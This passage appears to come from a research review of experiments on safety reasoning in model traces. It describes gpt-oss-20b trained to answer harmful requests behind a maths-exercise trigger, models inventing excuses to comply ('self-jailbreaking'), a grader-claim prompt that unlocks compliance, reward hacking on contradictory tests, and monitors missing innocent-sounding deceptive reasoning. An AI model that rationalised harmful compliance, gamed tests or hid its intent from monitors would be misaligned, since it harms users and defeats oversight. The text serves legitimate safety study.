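Safety-preserving sentences made up 8.5 per cent of the total. The share ranged from 6.4 per cent for QwQ-32B to 12.7 per cent for the larger DeepSeek model, and was 10.0 per cent for the smaller DeepSeek model.

Safety deliberation includes the safety-preserving labels as well as ethical deliberation, refusal suppression, constraint reframing, performative safety and intent rationalisation. Together these make up about 14 per cent of sentences. Adding intent assessment doubles the figure to 28 per cent, but in many of the added sentences the model may simply be working out what the user is asking for. The percentage therefore depends heavily on which labels are counted as safety deliberation.

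The labels also depend on what happens later in the trace. Under the labelling rules, a statement that an activity is illegal counts as risk acknowledgement if a refusal follows, but as performative safety if harmful compliance follows. All but 12 of the 1,018 traces went on to harmful content, yet risk acknowledgement was more than four times as common as performative safety. The labeller seems to have applied the rule loosely or judged by only the next few sentences. Either way, "safety-preserving" describes how a sentence reads, and such sentences usually didn't prevent the harm in these traces.

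In 70 per cent of the traces that reached harmful content, the five sentences before it included neither a safety-preserving sentence nor one that disabled safety or enabled compliance. An earlier warning could still have had an influence. But unaltered models evidently often start on a harmful task without any nearby sign of hesitation, so a similarly abrupt start in an abliterated model's trace isn't good evidence that the edit removed anything.

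Yamaguchi and colleagues did not count safety sentences before and after abliteration. The 10 per cent from *HarmThoughts* can't serve as the "before" figure for their models, because it comes from different requests and from a selection of harmful traces. A proper comparison would require running the same requests several times on both versions of a model and comparing only the compliant traces. Otherwise, a fall in warnings might only reflect the unaltered model's more frequent refusals, which tend to come with warnings.

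The count would need to include the number of safety sentences per trace as well as their share. Traces from the smaller DeepSeek model averaged 45.5 sentences, so a 10 per cent share is between four and five safety sentences per trace. If an altered model wrote the same number of safety sentences but its planning made the trace twice as long, the share would fall to 5 per cent even though the model deliberated about safety as much as before.

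Automatic labelling would add some error. On the full set of 16 labels, the best general-purpose model tested in *HarmThoughts* had an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.56, and a small model trained for the task reached 0.64. Simple classifiers using the models' hidden states exceeded 0.85 when they only had to separate harmful sentences from the rest. A first count could use such broad groups, but it would need human readers to distinguish concern about a request from excuses for it.

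## Training experiments that reward compliance

In a training experiment, researchers control what a model learns about safety beforehand and which behaviour they reward. This can bring them closer to explaining why the model writes safety deliberation, which reading a finished model's traces doesn't reveal. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss-20b for giving harmful answers, and compared it with versions that had first learned a written set of rules, including one against helping anyone cause serious harm.

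### Teaching the rules first

The rules came in a short document, or constitution. It told the model to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, prefer certain cheeses and favour America. The last two were included because gpt-oss-20b had neither preference beforehand, which made it easy to check whether the training had worked. The constitution had three versions with the same rules. One gave no reason for them, another cited the constitution's own authority, and the third cited American interests. The choice of version made little difference to any of the results below.

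The constitution training had three stages. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents about an assistant that follows the rules. Next they gave gpt-oss-20b questions with the constitution in its instructions and told it to cite the relevant parts in its analysis. They discarded examples whose reasoning relied on the model's built-in policies instead of the constitution, then trained the model on the remaining traces and answers without those instructions. In the last stage, reinforcement learning rewarded answers that followed the constitution, and the judge didn't see the trace.

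The second stage therefore taught the models to write about their rules as well as to follow them, which makes the later results harder to interpret.

### Rewarding harmful answers behind a trigger

The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking the harm rule, but only when a request carried a trigger. The trigger was the style of a formal maths exercise, with variables, constraints and something to maximise. Another model rewrote each harmful request in this style, and training included both versions. A judge scored how completely and usefully the response delivered what the user wanted, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers reversed the sign for harmful requests in plain form, so a full answer to one of those earned −1. The judge again saw only the final response.

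They measured the effect on 313 harmful requests that were not in the training set, with three attempts at each. A request counted as answered harmfully if its responses averaged at least 3 out of 5 for harm, where 3 means a serious non-violent crime or harm to identifiable people.

| Model | Before (%) | After 60 steps (%) | After 120 steps (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b | 8 | 82 | 92 |
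| Constitution-trained | 1.4 or less | 60 | 85–91 |
| Constitution-trained, with the constitution still rewarded on other prompts | 1.4 or less | 16–32 | 57–73 |

The constitution training slowed the change but didn't prevent it. Even when the judge kept rewarding answers that followed the constitution on every prompt except the rewritten harmful ones, the models learned to give harmful answers to most of those.

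A control experiment suggests that the harm rule did not cause the delay. The researchers deleted the rule from one constitution and repeated all three stages. The resulting model started out giving almost no harmful answers and reached 59 per cent after 60 steps, about the same as the models that had learned the rule.

The low starting point may explain much of the delay. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares 16 attempts at the same prompt, and the model learns from them only if their scores differ. If each attempt had an 8 per cent chance of producing a harmful answer, about 74 per cent of these groups would contain at least one, compared with about 15 per cent if the chance were 1 per cent. This calculation is rough, because the real chances vary by request and partly helpful answers also receive some reward, but it shows how a model could learn more slowly without its safety reasoning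 counteracting the training.

### What the traces contained afterwards

The models' reasoning differed much more than their final compliance rates. A separate language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, labelled the reasoning that preceded each harmful answer. Its input included the request and the trace but not the response. It could apply any number of eight labels to a trace and had to support each one with a verbatim quotation.

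Three of them recorded whether the model noticed a problem: it called the request harmful, cited a rule or policy, or stopped to consider whether to answer. The other five recorded reasons for going ahead:

- the request is hypothetical or only an academic exercise
- no rule covers it
- a disclaimer makes the answer acceptable
- the answer will stay general
- some other excuse

The judge's instructions excluded several things that could be mistaken for excuses, such as noting that the request was phrased as a maths problem or planning to mention the risks.

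By step 120, the constitution-trained models had argued that their rules did not apply before giving 92 per cent of their harmful answers, compared with 34 per cent for gpt-oss-20b without the constitution. This category includes every excuse on the list except the promise to stay general, so it is a little broader than its name suggests. The labels seem fairly reliable. When Claude Opus 4.8 relabelled a sample of 250 answers, its agreement with the original labels was 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

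The models' arguments for complying were often weak. One model reasoned that a shiv is "just a small weapon". Asked about using stolen credit card details, one model decided it could comply because this was "non-lethal crime", and another noted that the request was about crime "but not violence". All three constitutions contained wording meant to rule out such exceptions: "a harmful request stays harmful however it is phrased or presented".

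Without the constitution training, only 24 per cent of gpt-oss-20b's traces before harmful answers included a statement that the request was harmful or a question about whether to answer, compared with 86 per cent for the constitution-trained models. In one printed example, the model recited policy and refused a plainly worded request about preparing an illegal drug, then treated the rewritten version as an ordinary procedure to optimise.

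Both results fit the earlier expectation about which deliberation remains after training that rewards compliance. In gpt-oss-20b, the deliberation mostly disappeared when the trigger was present, while in the constitution-trained models it remained but led to an exception.

### Whether the justification enables compliance

The difference between 92 and 34 per cent probably comes from the constitution training. By step 120 both kinds of model answered around nine in ten of the same requests harmfully, so the requests they answered must have largely overlapped. The training may have strengthened the models' commitment to their rules, but it certainly made them write about those rules more often. A model that has practised citing its rules might keep citing them after the citations have stopped affecting its answers.

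Two plausible accounts of what the reward did could each explain the 92 per cent. In the first, the model's check of its rules still decides the outcome. If the model concludes that the rule applies, it refuses and receives a reward of about 0.1; if it finds an exception, it answers and receives up to 1. Training therefore makes the model more likely to find exceptions, and it complies because it has found a justification. In the second, training makes the model comply whatever it has written, and the argument is a habit that happens to fit the answer but does not cause it.

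Without the constitution, gpt-oss-20b learned to comply just as often with far fewer arguments, which slightly favours the second account. But a model that never brings up a rule has nothing to argue against, so the constitution-trained models may still have needed their justifications. The labels can't settle the question either, because the judge labelled only traces that came before harmful answers. We would also need to know how often the same arguments came before refusals.

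After 60 training steps, Khursheed and colleagues started the model's trace with a sentence about either checking the request against its constitution or restating the problem. The constitution sentence lowered the harmfulness rate in 11 of 12 trained models, but most of the reward's effect remained. Putting the full constitution in the model's instructions lowered the rate in all 12, but this also didn't bring refusals back close to their original level.

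The two opening sentences led to different outcomes in 677 of 3,458 comparisons. In 524 of these, the model refused after the constitution sentence but answered after the control, and in the other 153 it did the reverse. The constitution sentence therefore led to 371 more refusals than the control, a difference of about 11 percentage points. This suggests that text in a model's own trace can still influence whether it complies, even after training has rewarded compliance. The result is unusually relevant because it comes from altered models, but it concerns an inserted opening, not the justifications that the models wrote themselves.

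Reasoning may also make gpt-oss-20b more likely to follow written rules. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, gave the unaltered model scenarios in which following a written rule would harm a third party. Reasoning switched the model's choice directly between obeying and breaking the rule in 44 scenarios, and 42 of those switches were towards obeying. If reasoning tends to make the model follow a stated rule, then deciding that no rule applies could remove that effect. This is only an inference, since the scenarios were not harmful requests and the model had kept its refusals.

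Khursheed and colleagues showed that constitution training changes how models reason before complying, but not that the reasoning makes them comply. They did not test this directly, which could be done by replacing the justification with a neutral sentence and resampling. The models at step 60 would be well suited to this test because they still refused around 40 per cent of the rewritten requests.

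### How much depends on the trigger

Training also did not remove these models' refusals in the ordinary sense. They still refused plain harmful requests, and the reward penalized answering them. gpt-oss-20b became somewhat more likely to answer requests rewritten as programming tasks, but hardly changed on requests presented as a story or introduced with "Hypothetically".

The trigger could encourage justifications in two ways. The models had to distinguish between two versions of the same request, and reasoning about whether a rule applied may have helped them do that. A maths exercise also gives them an obvious excuse, that the problem is only academic. A model that has lost its refusals on all requests doesn't have to make this distinction, so the 92 per cent figure may not apply to it.

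A smaller experiment supports the idea that the trigger affects the reason the model gives for complying. Khursheed and colleagues replaced the maths rewrite with an opening paragraph in which the user claims to be one of the model's graders and to give low marks for hedging. They trained gpt-oss-20b once, without any constitution. By the end of training, it gave harmful answers to 96 per cent of requests with the paragraph and under 1 per cent without it. The model cited the grader's preference for full answers as a reason to comply before 94 per cent of those answers, and noted that the conversation might be a test before 22 per cent.

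We can't compare the 94 per cent directly with the earlier 34 because the judge used different labels here. But gpt-oss-20b can learn to give a reason almost every time without having learned a constitution. The reason also describes the training quite accurately, since the reward did favour full answers. That makes it less like a pretext than the claim that credit card fraud is harmless, though we don't know whether the model needed to write it down.

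### Reward hacking and monitors

The same researchers ran a parallel experiment on reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the task. They trained gpt-oss-20b and two constitution-trained models in coding environments that allowed reward hacking, then gave them programming tasks with contradictory tests, which they could pass only by hacking. On one set of tasks, the hack rate rose from 3 to 38 per cent for gpt-oss-20b, and reached 52 and 13 per cent for the constitution-trained models, despite their rule against gaming evaluations.

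Three Claude models then acted as monitors, with and without access to the reasoning. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 2 per cent of honest solutions. On the set based on real software repositories, all three caught fewer hacks by the constitution-trained models than by gpt-oss-20b.

Most of the gap came from which tasks each model hacked on, rather than from motivated reasoning fooling the monitors. On the 70 tasks where every model hacked, the monitors caught both kinds of model about equally often. Access to the trace made no difference for the two stronger monitors, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. For Haiku 4.5, it helped on one set of tasks and hurt on the other. The experiments didn't use models with their refusals removed, but they indicate that a monitor's catch rate can fall without the model becoming better at hiding its intentions.

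### Excuses after harmless training

Models can also learn to excuse compliance when training does not reward it. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) studied nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, including two distilled DeepSeek models. Their developers had trained them on subjects such as maths and coding, without setting out to remove refusals. Before this training, the original chat models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5 per cent of 313 harmful requests. Afterwards, the rates were between 60 and 95 per cent. An answer could count as harmful if it contained a single useful detail, so these figures are not comparable with those of Khursheed and colleagues.

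In some of these traces, the model identified a request as harmful and then invented a reason to help. Asked how to steal card details from a shop's customers, one model wrote that this was a serious crime, then that the user might be "a security professional trying to test defenses". In other traces, the reason was that the request was for a story, that answering might do some good, or that the user lived somewhere with different laws. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, after the tricks users try to get round a model's refusals.

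The models could still tell which requests were harmful. They correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal in more than 85 per cent of the traces with self-jailbreaking. When Yong and Bach directly asked three of the models whether requests were safe, the models classified 95 to 99 per cent of the harmful ones as unsafe.

The excuses also did not come directly from the training data, at least for one family of models. The s1.1 models learned from only about 1,000 reasoning examples, and Yong and Bach found none of the common excuse phrases, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical", in those examples. The training may have taught the models a general habit of looking for ways to complete a task, which then produced excuses when the task was harmful.

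Only about 20 to 60 per cent of the harmful answers involved self-jailbreaking, depending on the model. The 7-billion-parameter s1.1 model appeared more inclined to comply than the model it was trained from before it had written anything. Its hidden states at the last token of the prompt scored much higher on a measure of compliance. An excuse later in the trace may therefore be motivated reasoning.

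Yong and Bach tested the effect of the excuses by keeping the text before each one and regenerating the sentence until it no longer contained self-jailbreaking. The original sentences moved the model's hidden states towards compliance and lowered a measure of perceived harmfulness, while the replacements had almost no effect. The test didn't compare final answers, so it doesn't show how many of the models' responses would have changed.

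They also intervened on the model's perception of harm by pushing its hidden states, immediately after an excuse, in the direction associated with judging a request harmful. Without this push, about 90 per cent of the responses outlined how to carry out the request. Stronger pushes produced more refusals. In the printed example, the model began to worry that the user might be planning something illegal, and refused.

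So the model could still refuse after writing the excuse. The intervention shows that perceived harmfulness can affect whether the model answers, but raising it enough might cause a refusal regardless of what had lowered it.

In a simpler experiment, Yong and Bach added excuses written by an s1.1 model to harmful prompts, and other models with intact safety training complied more often. This is some evidence that the excuses can persuade a model, but these models read them as part of the user's message and may treat them differently from their own reasoning.

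There is better evidence that an excuse alone does not make a model comply. Yong and Bach retrained the 7-billion-parameter model with 50 added examples of reasoning about safety, which reduced its rate of harmful answers from 80 to 5 per cent. Around 37 per cent of its safe outputs still contained self-jailbreaking. In one published trace about writing a computer virus, the model considered offering a historical explanation, then decided to refuse. Evidently, the same kind of sentence can come before compliance or refusal, depending on how inclined the model is to comply.

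### Excuses that nobody trained

In both sets of experiments, training affected the trace directly in some way. Khursheed and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which it did not. In that experiment, researchers took Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without reasoning, and fine-tuned it with reasoning switched off on subtly harmful advice, such as bad medical advice. They switched reasoning back on for testing. The model sometimes openly planned to deceive the user. At other times it wrote an innocent-sounding falsehood, such as the claim that taking five sleeping pills at once is a normal dose.

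The model still had the correct information. When the researchers changed the conversation format to one unlike the training examples, the model answered questions about sleeping pills as accurately as before. It had learned to give bad answers and then wrote reasoning to support them, without any examples of such reasoning to copy. A monitor often missed this reasoning when it sounded innocent, because the monitor would have needed to know the right dose to recognise the problem.

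The questions were mostly harmless but received harmful answers, so the model usually had no reason to refuse. The experiment is still relevant to models whose refusals were removed by fine-tuning only on final responses, since it suggests that such a model can start writing justifications as a side effect.

| Experiment | Training on the trace | Harmful answers encouraged | Rules or safety taught first | Harmful answers with justifications |
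| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b, maths trigger | Reinforced with the whole output, not graded | Yes, behind the trigger | No | 34% |
| Constitution-trained gpt-oss-20b, maths trigger | Examples citing the rules, then the same reinforcement | Yes, behind the trigger | Yes | 92% |
| Yong and Bach's models | Usually examples from maths, science or coding | No | No | About 20–60% |
| Qwen3-32B, harmful advice | None | Yes, by imitation | No | Some, no overall rate |

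The last column can't be used as a ranking, because each group of researchers counted different things. The experiments do show that models can write justifications without a reward for harmful answers and without any training on the trace. We therefore can't use a justification in an altered model's trace to identify how the model was altered.

Only the two gpt-oss rows form a controlled comparison. The constitution-trained models differed in both what they had learned about the rules and how they had learned to reason about them. Training another version on the same constitution, but with no traces that cite it, would help separate these two effects. If its rate of justification fell to around 34 per cent, most of the difference would come from a habit of writing about rules. If the rate stayed near 92 per cent, that would suggest that a model that has learned a rule tends to justify breaking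 it.

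## Experiments that regenerate the text of the trace

Two studies have tested how much the trace influences refusal by holding part of the text fixed and generating what follows many times. Both used models that can still refuse. Their results conflict less than their conclusions. Yamaguchi and colleagues concluded that the trace causally influences whether the model refuses, while Ri and colleagues concluded that it largely serves as "post-hoc rationalization".

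### Fixing the whole trace

Yamaguchi and colleagues collected 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from five public test sets. For their first comparison, they added 500 borderline prompts because some models, particularly gpt-oss-20b, refused so many of the original ones. Each model wrote five traces per prompt and five responses per trace, for up to 25 responses to each prompt. A grading model scored each response for compliance from 0 to 1.

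If a model settles on an outcome before it starts writing, it shouldn't matter which of the five traces it happens to write. The researchers therefore compared two averages:

spread with the prompt fixed = average over i of σ(sᵢ)

spread with the prompt and trace fixed = average over i and j of σ(sᵢⱼ)

Here σ is the standard deviation, sᵢ is the list of all scores for prompt i, and sᵢⱼ is the list of scores for responses that followed trace j of that prompt.

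For example, suppose a prompt has two traces, and every response after the first scores 0 while every response after the second scores 1. The spread over all the responses is 0.5, but the spread within each trace is 0, so the choice of trace explains all the variation. If half the responses after each trace scored 0 and half scored 1, the spread would be 0.5 overall and within each trace, and the choice of trace would explain none of the variation.

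| Unaltered model | Spread, prompt fixed | Spread, prompt and trace fixed | Fall (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93 |

Once gpt-oss-20b has written its trace, the outcome is almost certain. But the outcome varied little to begin with, because the model refused most prompts every time. The trace could still have played a role, since a model could use it to reach the same decision on every attempt.

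The table somewhat overstates the effect of the trace, because the spread tends to be smaller in a sample of five responses than in one of 25. Suppose 24 of the 25 responses to a prompt score 0 and one scores 1. The spread over all 25 is about 0.20. Four of the five traces have a spread of 0 and the other has a spread of 0.40, so the average within traces is 0.08. That is a fall of 59 per cent, although one stray response is almost no evidence that the trace matters. On prompts where the model is evenly split, sample size would produce a fall of only about 12 per cent. It could therefore account for some of the fall in the first three models, but not for a fall of 93 per cent in gpt-oss-20b. Shuffling each prompt's responses among its traces and recalculating the spread would show how much of the fall comes from sample size.

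Individual prompts provide better evidence. For a request about identity theft, the distilled Llama model generated five traces, with ten responses to each. The traces' average scores were 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, and all ten responses to any given trace received the same score. If each response were a coin flip, ten responses to one trace would agree only about once in 512 tries. The traces also started from the same prompt and the same hidden states, so only the randomly sampled tokens could have made them diverge. On such prompts, the text of the trace clearly affects whether the model complies, though the safety deliberation may not be the part responsible.

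### The opening sentence

Yamaguchi and colleagues adapted a resampling method from *Thought Anchors* to find where in the trace the outcome settles. They gave the model the prompt alone, then the prompt with the first sentence of an existing trace, then with the first two sentences, and so on. From each point, the model wrote the rest of the trace and a response ten times. The outcome has settled when the ten responses agree.

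They ran this test on two models, with 32 prompts for each, sampled from those where the choice of trace clearly decided the outcome, meaning that the spread was at least 0.43 over all responses and at most 0.03 on average within a trace. If responses either refuse or comply in full, a prompt with five finished traces can qualify only if two or three of them led to compliance. Qualifying prompts are uncommon for gpt-oss-20b, whose average spread was 0.045, so at most about a tenth of its prompts could have reached 0.43.

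In the distilled Llama model, the spread dropped sharply over the first few sentences, and in many cases almost disappeared after the first. In gpt-oss-20b, it narrowed gradually throughout the trace. Because of this contrast, Yamaguchi and colleagues suggested that distillation may produce deliberation without its full function.

Besides the difference in size, the choice of prompts could explain the contrast, because each model had its own set. The three examples printed for the Llama model ask for help with identity theft, fake news meant to cause panic, and a false story about a politician. The examples for gpt-oss-20b include a request for a post arguing against surrogacy and a question about phrases that might unintentionally trigger thoughts of self-harm. A model may well need more sentences to decide about requests like these last two, because it isn't obvious that it should refuse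 them.

The researchers then took opening sentences from the Llama model's traces and had it continue from each one 15 times. They also gave the same openings to the distilled Qwen model, which learned from the same teacher. These are the average compliance scores for the identity-theft request, including the three openings described earlier:

| Opening sentence (shortened) | Distilled Llama | Distilled Qwen |
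| --- | --- | --- |
| "I'm trying to figure out how someone might" do this | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| "I'm trying to figure out how someone could" do this | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| "I'm trying to figure out how to educate someone" | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| A "really concerning question where someone is asking" | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| "Someone is asking me how" to do this | 0.00 | 0.13 |

Yamaguchi and colleagues published results for 28 openings across six prompts. Nine of the openings state that the user or someone else is asking for something. Eight of these had an average score of 0.00 in the Llama model, and the other had 0.07. Another 14 openings present the task as the model's own, without mentioning anyone who asked for it. Their scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.99 and averaged 0.75. The remaining five refer in some other way to the user, the query or a person being helped, and scored between 0.00 and 0.39.

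The distilled Qwen model followed the same pattern. It scored at most 0.15 on the nine openings that mention a request, and averaged 0.88 on the 14 that don't. The two models have different base models, so they may have learned these associations from DeepSeek-R1. Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't test the openings on DeepSeek-R1. A model with an unrelated teacher would also be a useful control. If it showed the same pattern, the cause would probably be more general.

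Only one of the nine openings that mention a request expresses concern about it. So most of the sentences that switched these models between refusing and complying were not safety deliberation, though they may have worked by determining whether the model deliberated about safety later. For example, a model may consider who is asking and why if its trace begins with someone else's question, but go straight to planning if it begins with the model's own task. The experiment can't distinguish this indirect effect from a direct effect of the opening on the response, because the model rewrote everything after the first sentence.

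### Predicting refusal from the first token

Ri and colleagues studied Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b. They used 2,500 adversarial harmful prompts, because most standard test sets were too easy for some of the models. They also used 2,885 harmless prompts of the kind that models often refuse by mistake. Four classifiers judged each final response, and for most tests a response counted as a refusal if at least three classifiers labeled it as one.

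They first trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict refusal from the model's hidden state at the first token of the trace. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen refusal higher than a randomly chosen compliant response. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The probe reached between 0.84 and 0.95, depending on the model and on whether the prompts were harmful or harmless. For yes-or-no predictions, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliant responses) was 76 to 88 per cent.

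The first word alone was a poor predictor of the outcome. On harmful and harmless prompts together, a control probe given only the text of the first token had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.60, while the probe with access to the hidden state reached 0.90 to 0.97. The combined set is an easier test, because a probe can score well on it partly by distinguishing harmful topics from harmless ones.

The signal was weak over most of the prompt and rose sharply near its end. Refusals and compliant responses were then easy to tell apart at the start of the trace, harder in the middle, and easier again at the end. This dip could occur without the model becoming undecided, because the measure divides the distance between the two groups by the variation within them, and traces about different topics naturally vary more in the middle. Esakkiraja and colleagues found a similar early signal outside safety. Before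 a model had written any reasoning, a probe could sometimes predict whether it would use a tool.

The probe predicts which prompts the model will refuse, but it can't explain much about why the same prompt leads to refusal in one trace and compliance in another. At the first token, all the traces for a prompt have nearly the same hidden state. For Olmo-3-7B-Think, the text-only control scored exactly 0.500, as it would if every trace began with the same token. If so, the probe would have to make the same prediction for every trace of a given prompt. Of the distilled Llama model's five identity-theft traces, three led to refusal and two to compliance, so a single prediction for all five would have been wrong about at least two.

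### What later reasoning adds

Ri and colleagues next measured how far the start of a trace settles the outcome. They sampled eight traces per prompt, cut each one after 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of its length, and had the model give eight final responses from each cut. If q is the share of those responses that refuse, then

continuation variance = average over traces of 4q(1 − q).

The factor of 4 makes the maximum equal to 1. When q = 0.5, a response is as likely to comply as not, and the value is 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. When q = 0.05, 19 responses in 20 comply, and the value is 4 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.19. With q estimated from only eight responses per cut, a true q of 0.5 would give 0.875 on average.

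The continuation variance was below 0.2 in all four models after the first 20 per cent of the trace, and it fell further at later cuts. An average near 0.2 could mean that the continuations of almost every trace split about 95 to 5, or that four traces in five have fully settled and the fifth is still a coin flip. In either case, the model's answer is usually predictable after a short stretch of reasoning.

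That isn't enough to show that later reasoning seldom changes the outcome, because the model had to answer at the cut, without finishing its trace. If it always complied when stopped after 20 per cent of the trace but always refused after finishing, the continuation variance would be zero at both points even though the later reasoning had reversed the outcome. *Thought Anchors* describes a related problem. If the model reliably writes a decisive sentence late in the trace, forcing an answer before that sentence can't show how the earlier text leads to it.

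Ri and colleagues got more direct evidence by switching reasoning on and off. They generated 32 responses to each prompt in each condition and compared the majority outcomes. The majority outcome was the same with and without reasoning for 70 to 97 per cent of prompts, depending on the model and the set of prompts. Reasoning made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning more likely to comply with both harmful and harmless prompts. It made gpt-oss-20b more likely to refuse both, so no model became better at telling the two apart. Forcing the models to keep reasoning past the point where they would have stopped made little further difference.

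A change on up to 30 per cent of prompts is still fairly large. The comparison also considers only the majority outcome for each prompt, so it misses cases where reasoning raises compliance from 55 to 95 per cent. When Ri and colleagues counted smaller shifts as well, they again found no general improvement, though Phi-4-Reasoning was a mild exception.

They also inserted safety text into the trace that had the model stop repeatedly to check whether its writing was harmful. This lowered Olmo-3-7B-Think's compliance with harmful prompts to 38 per cent, nearly as far as the short safety text described earlier, and again raised refusals of harmless ones. It had no effect on Qwen3-8B, which still complied with 87 per cent of harmful prompts. The same text can evidently have a large effect on one unaltered model and none on another, so results from unaltered models may not carry over to altered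 ones.

### Changes of stance

The test closest to the question of vestigial deliberation examined places where a trace shifts between refusal and compliance. Ri and colleagues gave each model 500 prompts, half of them harmful, and sampled four traces per prompt. Three other language models labelled each sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. All three agreed on 64 per cent of the sentences in a sample. Where they disagreed, the sentence took the majority label if there was one.

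A stance change is a switch from refusal-leaning to compliance-leaning text or the reverse. Ri and colleagues cut the trace at the last sentence of the old stance and again at the last sentence of the new one, then generated 100 final responses from each cut. They calculated

shift = d × (refusal rate after − refusal rate before),

where d is +1 if the trace turned towards refusal and −1 if it turned towards compliance. Suppose the refusal rate rises from 30 to 55 per cent. If the new text argued for refusing, the shift is +0.25, so the text moved the outcome in the direction it stated. If it argued for complying, the shift is −0.25.

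Between 15 and 34 per cent of traces contained at least one stance change. Most of these changes, as noted earlier, had no statistically significant effect on the responses, but nearly all of those that did pushed in the stated direction. The averages per trace show how the models differed:

| Unaltered model | Stance changes per trace | With a significant effect | Share with an effect (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
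| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 | 8 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 | 13 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 | 21 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.32 | 0.09 | 28 |

Qwen3-8B changed its stance almost four times as often as gpt-oss-20b, but the two had about the same number of changes that mattered. A long back-and-forth in a trace is therefore not a sign that the reasoning has more effect. The higher share of changes that mattered in gpt-oss-20b fits the earlier guess that deliberative alignment gave its safety deliberation a real function, but a comparison of four models can't confirm this, because they differ in many other ways.

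A real effect can fail to reach statistical significance. If about half the responses are refusals, a test with 100 responses on each side would detect a change of 10 percentage points only about 30 per cent of the time. Changes of this size could be common when the refusal rate is near 50 per cent and still mostly go undetected.

However, most changes happened far from the middle, where the outcome was already nearly settled. Text there could show a large effect only if it pushed against that outcome. For example, if 98 per cent of responses already refuse, an argument for complying could lower refusals by up to 98 points, so if the rate doesn't change, the argument very probably had no effect. The result would be much more informative if Ri and colleagues had reported text that pushed towards the likely outcome separately from text that pushed against it.

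The test also leaves out a lot of safety deliberation. If the model raises concerns throughout a trace and then refuses, there is no stance change, so the trace's safety sentences are not counted. Motivated reasoning in refusal-removed models usually does include a stance change, because the model warns once and then argues for helping. The test would usefully measure whether that argument raised compliance, but not the effect of the warning, which comes before the first cut and so is present in both conditions.

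### How both conclusions can be right

To compare the measures, suppose a model writes ten traces for one prompt. Six always lead to compliance and four always lead to refusal, and the first sentence of each trace determines which. With reasoning switched off, the model also complies 60 per cent of the time.

Yamaguchi and colleagues' measure of spread falls from 0.49 to 0 once the trace is fixed, so the trace completely determines the outcome. Ri and colleagues would find zero continuation variance after 20 per cent of the trace and the same majority outcome with reasoning on and off. A probe at the first token would make about the same prediction for all ten traces and be right for six of them. Ri and colleagues could therefore be accurate in reporting that later reasoning hardly matters, even if Yamaguchi and colleagues accurately reported that the trace decides whether the model complies.

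The difference comes partly from averaging. Continuation variance measures disagreement among responses to the same partial trace and is then averaged over traces, so it doesn't show differences between traces. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared two spreads designed to reveal those differences. Ri and colleagues had eight traces per prompt and could have compared them in the same way.

The choice of prompts matters too. Yamaguchi and colleagues ran their sentence-level test only on prompts where the outcome depended on the trace, whereas Ri and colleagues included prompts on which the model nearly always does the same thing. The overall averages from Yamaguchi and colleagues also show little variation in outcomes, at least for the two models that both studies used. The spread was only 0.045 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.105 for Qwen3-8B, so most prompts must have had almost the same outcome on every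 attempt.

Most of the tests by Ri and colleagues concern text after the start of the trace. Their evidence supports the claim that later text seldom changes the outcome in these four models. It does not establish that the trace as a whole is a rationalisation, because the first fifth can easily contain the sentence that decides the outcome on some prompts.

The pessimistic reading is still more relevant to safety deliberation. Remarks about legality usually come after the opening, often once the outcome has settled, and the openings that decided the outcome in distilled models rarely mentioned harm. However, neither study replaced a single safety sentence with a neutral one. Yang and colleagues, who steered a distilled model while holding its trace fixed, also note that they did not test removing the ethical reasoning.

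### The same test on an abliterated model

No published experiment seems to have resampled the trace of an abliterated model. The closest results come from models altered in other ways. Khursheed and colleagues studied models that had been rewarded for harmful answers, and found that inserting a reminder of the constitution at the start of the trace lowered compliance somewhat. Yong and Bach regenerated excuses in models that had lost refusals through harmless training, but measured the effect on hidden states instead of final responses.

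Ri and colleagues also came close, by accident, to testing a model with weakened refusals. They fine-tuned each of their models with several methods meant to improve safety. Two of these, STAR-1 and SafeKey, instead raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance with harmful prompts from 27 per cent to more than 70 per cent. Across the models trained with these two methods, stance changes became rarer, but the number that had a significant effect stayed about the same. This would be interesting evidence about weakened refusals if it held for gpt-oss-20b on its own, but the published averages combine that model with others that became more cautious.

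Part of the test on abliterated models might need no new text. In their main test of abliteration, Yamaguchi and colleagues again sampled five traces per prompt and five responses per trace, but they reported only the overall scores. Calculating how much scores vary within each trace, with shuffled responses as a control, would show whether the choice of trace still affects the outcome after abliteration. Qwen3-8B would be a good model to start with, because about half of its responses still scored near zero. Researchers would need to separate out unfinished traces, which also scored 0 and would otherwise look like refusals.

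Testing the safety deliberation itself would take more work:

1. Collect traces from the altered model that contain a safety sentence, including traces that end in refusal.
2. Cut each trace just before that sentence. From the cut, let the altered model write alternatives until it produces one with no safety content.
3. Generate the rest of the trace and the response many times from both versions, with the alteration active throughout.
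4. Set aside runs in which the safety content returns after the replacement, and report how often that happens.
5. Compare compliance rates, then compare the detail and framing of the compliant responses.

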